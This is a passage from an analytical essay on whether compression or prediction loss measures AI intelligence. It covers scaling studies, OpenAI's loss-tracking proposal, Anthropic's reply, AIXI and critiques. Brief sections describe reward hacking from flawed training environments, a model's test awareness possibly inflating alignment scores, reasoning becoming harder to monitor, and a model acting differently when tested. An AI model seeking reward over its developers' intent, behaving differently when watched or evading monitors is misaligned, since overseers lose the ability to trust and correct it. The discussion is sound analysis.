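A correlation across models doesn't show that compression causes ability. A company with more computing power, better data and better engineers will get both a lower loss and higher scores. Training on prediction must produce some of the ability, since a base model has had no other training. But a reduction in loss may not always make a model more capable. For example, a program that memorised the populations of American towns would save bits on enwik9 and be no better at arithmetic. To test whether lower loss itself raises scores, someone would have to lower the loss in several different ways, with the same computing power each time, and see whether scores always rose.

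The linear relationship between compression and capability is also in doubt. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried newer coding models on the same kind of Python tests and found no clear relation between scores and compression. One problem was that base models often failed to give answers in a usable form; on one benchmark, the small model StarCoder2-3B produced 136 empty answers.

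To fix this, the researchers briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples in the right format, drawn from sources the models had largely seen before. The number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B fell to one. The researchers also added other programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. They then found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score.

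If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, the score itself follows a curve. Each equal saving in bits would then multiply the score by the same factor, adding more points for a strong model than for a weak one. Xuyang and colleagues think Huang's line was a section of this curve that looked straight.

The curve isn't firmly established either. Its correlation is hardly stronger than Huang's, and the researchers chose the logarithm after comparing how well each version fitted. Nor can any score keep multiplying once it nears 100%. The shape probably depends a lot on how hard the tests are. Both studies support the claim that models with lower loss tend to score higher, but neither provides a reliable way to convert a difference in bits into a difference in ability.

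### The Turing test result

Mahoney's claim was about the Turing test, and in 2025 a language model passed a version of it. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, 56% of the time with the persona and 38% without.

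The effect of the persona fits Mahoney's argument quite well. In the formula P(a|q), the instructions are part of q, and a good model of human conversation should answer differently when the text before its reply describes a different speaker. The same network can therefore pass or fail depending on the text it is given.

But this test didn't measure prediction alone, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. That training may have helped it stay in character, and it probably hurt when there was no persona, because few people chatting with a stranger sound like a helpful assistant. A direct test of Mahoney's claim would give a base model only a conversation to continue.

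Judges should pick a perfect imitation of a person as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it must have matched their idea of a human better than the real people did. This resembles Mahoney's roses example, in which the machine that always says "red" wins. The result supports his point that a machine can pass without being an ideal model of human language. It is weaker evidence that prediction alone is enough, although prediction clearly supplied most of what GPT-4.5 needed.

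### OpenAI's proposal to track loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using prediction loss to track AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the many methods AI developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He argues that progress on better compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI.

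This is close to what Mahoney had been saying since 1999. The post's opening mentions neither Mahoney nor Hutter, and it links to an article on Shannon's source coding theorem for the equivalence between compression and prediction.

For some time, OpenAI has measured its models on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among that model's developers, quotes one of them calling the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" and joking that a model is its loss on that code. However, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. Mahoney considered an unpublished file for his benchmark but rejected it because he wanted the public to be able to verify the results.

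The post reports log-perplexity, which is cross-entropy per token in natural-log units, as Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the figures below, and Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) also gives 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76. The value for GPT-4.5 is from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last two columns convert the loss into bits and into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

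| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

These losses are well below Hoffmann's 1.69 because code is more regular than most web text, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. The range in the bottom row is around one bit per token, which means the model is about as unsure of the next token as it would be of a coin toss. Nothing special should happen at one bit, since the loss per token depends on how OpenAI splits code into tokens.

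The link between loss and particular abilities is the weakest part of the proposal. OpenAI matched the mathematics results to a loss of 0.76 after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful because it could prove wrong, but "transformative" is too vague for a precise test.

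Pachocki wants the figures to help companies pace AI development. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so, as oaoage reports, outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are.

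### Why did loss start falling faster?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after the post. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe log-perplexities for 13 models and fit two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the newer rate continued, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

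Hoffmann's formula suggests the opposite, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in parameters and data than the last. OpenAI may have used much more computing power for training, or found ways to use it more efficiently. The published chart can't distinguish between these explanations because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computing power.

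The measurements may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* warns that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token can stay level while the loss per character falls. Huang's study avoided this problem by using bits per character. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The change of tokens could hide progress around 2024, but it doesn't explain a sharp fall that began almost two years later.

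The loss also fell unevenly during the slower period before 2026. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than three years' worth at 0.022 a year. Then, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became far more capable. Huang's study could not have detected this kind of progress, because most of it came from training done after the base model is finished.

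## Does compression leave out goals and action?

Much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model does not show up in prediction loss. Critics object more broadly that predicting the world is different from wanting something and acting to get it. Hutter's AIXI theory, on which Mahoney bases his strongest claim, is useful for testing this objection because prediction and reward are separate in its mathematics.

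### Prediction and reward in AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that acts, observes the result, receives a reward in the form of a number, and repeats. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. In simplified form, it chooses the plan π that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum covers every program q that fits what the agent has seen so far. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward the agent would collect within a fixed time limit if it followed plan π and q were the true world.

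Prediction comes from the factor 2^(−ℓ(q)), which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Short explanations therefore count most, but longer ones still count. Mahoney's summary simplifies this by having the agent assume the shortest program. The goal comes from the factor R(q, π).

Suppose two agents each control the gate of an irrigation channel. Both use the same predictor, so they would compress the same record of past floods to exactly the same size. The predictor gives a 90% chance that the field will flood if the gate opens and a 20% chance if it stays shut. One agent earns a point if the field floods, and the other earns a point if it stays dry. The first opens the gate because it expects 0.9 points from opening it and 0.2 from leaving it shut. The second leaves the gate shut because it expects 0.8 points from doing so and 0.1 from opening it.

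In the full theory, the programs also produce the rewards, so AIXI has to learn what brings reward. But an agent that subtracted rewards instead of adding them could use the same predictions to avoid rewards.

The theory therefore supports the view that ideal action needs good prediction, at least of whatever affects the reward, but not the view that prediction determines what an agent will try to do. In the FAQ for his Human Knowledge Compression Contest, Hutter informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he gives compression and utility maximisation as the key concepts for a formal definition. Mahoney's heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence" leaves out utility maximisation.

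### Is predicting the next token a goal?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models lack goals. Like Hutter, he regards intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal about the world, because the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. He also argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. Without a goal, he said, no action counts as better than another, so the model can't learn from the results of its actions.

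This accurately describes how a base model learns. During training, its predictions never change the text that comes next. When people use the model, its output does affect what happens, but training on prediction never scored those effects.

Sutton's contrast between what people say and what will happen is less sharp than he suggests. Lab reports, repair manuals and records of software bugs all describe the results of actions, and a model has to learn something about those results to predict the text. But it learns only about results that somebody wrote down, and it can't run an experiment to check them.

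### Objections about learning and explanation

Other critics would object even if compression included a goal. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, if two programs play chess equally well, the one that needed fewer games to learn is more intelligent.

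By that standard, a language model's loss means little unless we know how much text the model was trained on. This objection applies less to Mahoney's benchmark than to large language models, because every entrant compresses the same gigabyte and any knowledge built into the program counts towards its size. But the benchmark tests only one kind of skill, whereas Chollet wants to know how quickly a system can learn unfamiliar ones.

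In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett disputes the preference for short explanations. He argues that among hypotheses that fit the known examples, the best is the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities. In experiments on binary arithmetic, these "weak" hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

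Bennett's proof contradicts the claim in Hutter's FAQ that the model with the smallest combined size of model and compressed data gives the best predictions. Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, whereas Hutter's theory assumes that simple worlds are more likely, and neither proof can establish which assumption fits our world. Bennett's argument is mainly a problem for rules that reward short programs, such as the Hutter Prize's, whereas training a language model lowers its loss without searching for the shortest hypothesis.

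A philosophical objection, from Queloz and Beckmann's *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), is that data can be compressed without being understood. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating common terms, but would have learned nothing about the heavens. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding is a mental model of how the parts of a subject relate. Such a model makes prediction and therefore compression possible, but they describe compression as only its "shadow".

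The example is evidence against the idea that all compression is understanding, but it is weaker evidence against Mahoney's claim, which concerns the best compression. Shorthand saves about the same share of every new entry, while Kepler's laws predict where the planet will be, so only the difference from the prediction needs storing. Given a long enough catalogue, Kepler's laws should compress it more than shorthand does. In practice, however, compressors can do well with methods that resemble shorthand. For example, bsc-m03 passed the supposed AI threshold mainly by rearranging text.

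Queloz and Beckmann report that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. He argues that predicting the end of a detective story requires understanding the facts, lies and motives in it. That seems right, but the compression score barely reflects it. Identifying the culprit among eight equally likely suspects saves only 3 bits, while a novel of 500,000 characters takes about 500,000 bits at 1 bit per character.

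Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that prediction always relies on existing structures, such as grammar, causes and the division of the world into objects, but doesn't explain where those structures come from. In their view, real intelligence must generate new structures, connect them through reasons and keep an identity over time.

Wang and Ji's point about structure is weak against neural compressors such as nncp, which starts with an untrained network and has to find whatever grammar it uses in the file itself. They also argue that if any sufficiently complex functional system counted as intelligent, so would a huge lookup table. Mahoney's size rule rules out that example, because the table's size would count towards the score. Their demand for a lasting identity is harder to answer, since a model could predict text perfectly without having one, but this objection is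 partly a disagreement about what "intelligence" should mean.

### Can a predictor get its goals from elsewhere?

Human text is full of people pursuing goals. A model that predicts the moves in a recorded chess game has to predict what players do when they are trying to win. So a user can put a goal in the prompt, and the model will continue as someone with that goal would. The goal is then part of q in Mahoney's formula P(a|q), as GPT-4.5's persona was in the Turing test.

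This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a predictor can't produce purposeful behaviour. But the goal still comes from outside the predictor, as it does for the two agents at the irrigation gate. Prediction also limits how well the model pursues the goal. If 30% of players blunder in a certain position, an exact model of those players should blunder there 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward winning moves no matter how rarely people play them.

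Another reply extends compression to whole systems that use tools and feedback. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure how many bits of help a system needs to produce an acceptable result. A sender and a receiver both have the task description, so its bits are not counted. The sender transmits a hint, which the receiver turns into an answer using its model and tools. A tool's value is the average number of bits it saves.

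When many answers would be acceptable, the sender can try numbered random seeds, each of which makes the system behave in a repeatable way, and transmit the number of one that produces an acceptable answer. With 1,024 seeds, that takes 10 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate the method. If no seed works, the sender encodes a specific answer with arithmetic coding.

Qin and Zhang tried their measure on reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents, and stories for which only the meaning mattered. Added components such as tools, rules and retrieved documents shortened the code in all five. In chess, for example, a program that includes the rules can exclude illegal moves and so encode the legal ones in fewer bits. Qin and Zhang describe the experiments as small and exploratory.

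The measure brings tools and feedback into the theory of compression, but not goals. Someone has to choose the task and decide which answers are acceptable before anyone can count bits. The use of seeds also hides differences in reliability. A system that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will almost certainly succeed with at least one of 1,024 seeds, so it needs the same 11 bits as a system that always succeeds. This difference matters for action because the sender can discard failures, while an agent sending an email or moving money may get only one attempt.

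### Models with equal loss

If prediction were all that mattered, models with the same loss should be about equally capable. In his December 2026 reply to OpenAI, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

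| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's, but among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. o3 also beat GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

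Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is very likely right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also use more computing power for each question. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table also includes evidence that better prediction helps. GPT-4.5, which like GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, had a lower loss and beat GPT-4o by 10 points.

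A larger comparison comes from Vladimir Ivanov, working at the research group Aether. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each one, using text newer than any of the models' training data and correcting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula of this kind:

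score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The value of c, the yearly rise in scores among models with equal loss, was 6.9 ECI points. That is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models of the period. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other text.

So about half the pace of progress remained after accounting for loss. The formula can't identify the cause, because the release date reflects everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Nineteen models is also a small sample, and Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading private models.

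The abilities that reinforcement learning improved may be fairly specific. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits it with dramatic gains in reasoning and in pursuing objectives as an agent, such as in software engineering. That is close to what Sutton said prediction lacked. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check for success.

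These results are compatible with Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from prediction. Every model in both comparisons began as a base model, so neither comparison tests what reinforcement learning could do without one. But how well developers harness a base model matters a great deal, and the loss doesn't measure it.

### What would happen if companies capped loss?

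The same evidence is central to Kaplan's case against relying on loss to pace AI development. A cap between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Such a cap would also give developers a reason to build smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning.

Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Their scores, where lower is better, were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the weakest base model to the strongest.

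Four models are weak evidence that better predictors are easier to align. The strongest of them, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness that it was in a test, and Kaplan admits that this may have improved its behaviour. Better prediction also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will also improve. This is plausible, but they may not improve fast enough.

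A company could also make its loss look worse than it is by changing the last stage of training or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't buy a model for its loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. By contrast, a company could lower its ECI score only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

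Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that loss measures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", and that differences in data and tokens make it hard to use loss to compare or regulate companies. He still considers loss figures highly useful and wants every leading developer to publish them. Ivanov's estimate fits this position well. If it carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and the cap would slow progress less if companies shifted the saved effort to reinforcement learning.

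Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would also measure capability after all training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

### Mahoney on control

In his December 2025 essay *The Future of AI*, Mahoney recalls the old fear of a machine that surpasses human intelligence and then builds still better machines. He writes that people would be unable to control such a machine "because control requires prediction and prediction measures intelligence".

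Mahoney still accepts that argument about control, but he rejects the idea of a single threshold at which machines overtake people, since computers have long been smarter than people on some tests and not on others. This view is sensible, but it makes his claim that compression equals general intelligence harder to defend, because if he is right, no single score could rank minds in general.

Mahoney's conclusion about control follows only if controlling a system means predicting each thing it will do. A chess player may be unable to predict any of a stronger program's moves but still know they will all be legal, because the software running the game rejects illegal ones. Predicting whether a system will stay within a limit can take far less information than predicting exactly what it will do.

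Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules settle which moves are legal. Enforcing a limit such as "cause no serious harm" requires someone to predict which actions would cause serious harm. A system that predicts better than its overseers may find an action that their rules permit but whose effects they didn't foresee. Mahoney's argument is therefore weak for limits that a simple mechanism can enforce but remains a serious concern for limits that depend on judging consequences.

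People can also predict a program without matching its intelligence by running a copy on the same input, just as the identical twin in Shannon's thought experiment could reproduce the subject's guesses. But they have to know the input in advance, and a copy that detects it is being tested may behave differently from the program in use.

Whether better prediction is dangerous also depends on the system's goals, which a compression score doesn't measure. A patient can't predict a surgeon's every movement and doesn't need to, provided the surgeon wants the patient to recover.

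The danger that worries Mahoney most could arise even if people keep control of the machines. He expects machines to give people everything they want except happiness. He predicts that most people will live alone with robotic companions and personalized entertainment, lose the skills they need to talk to one another, and stop having children. In this scenario, the machines cause harm by giving people what they ask for. Mahoney offers little evidence for the scale or timing of this forecast.
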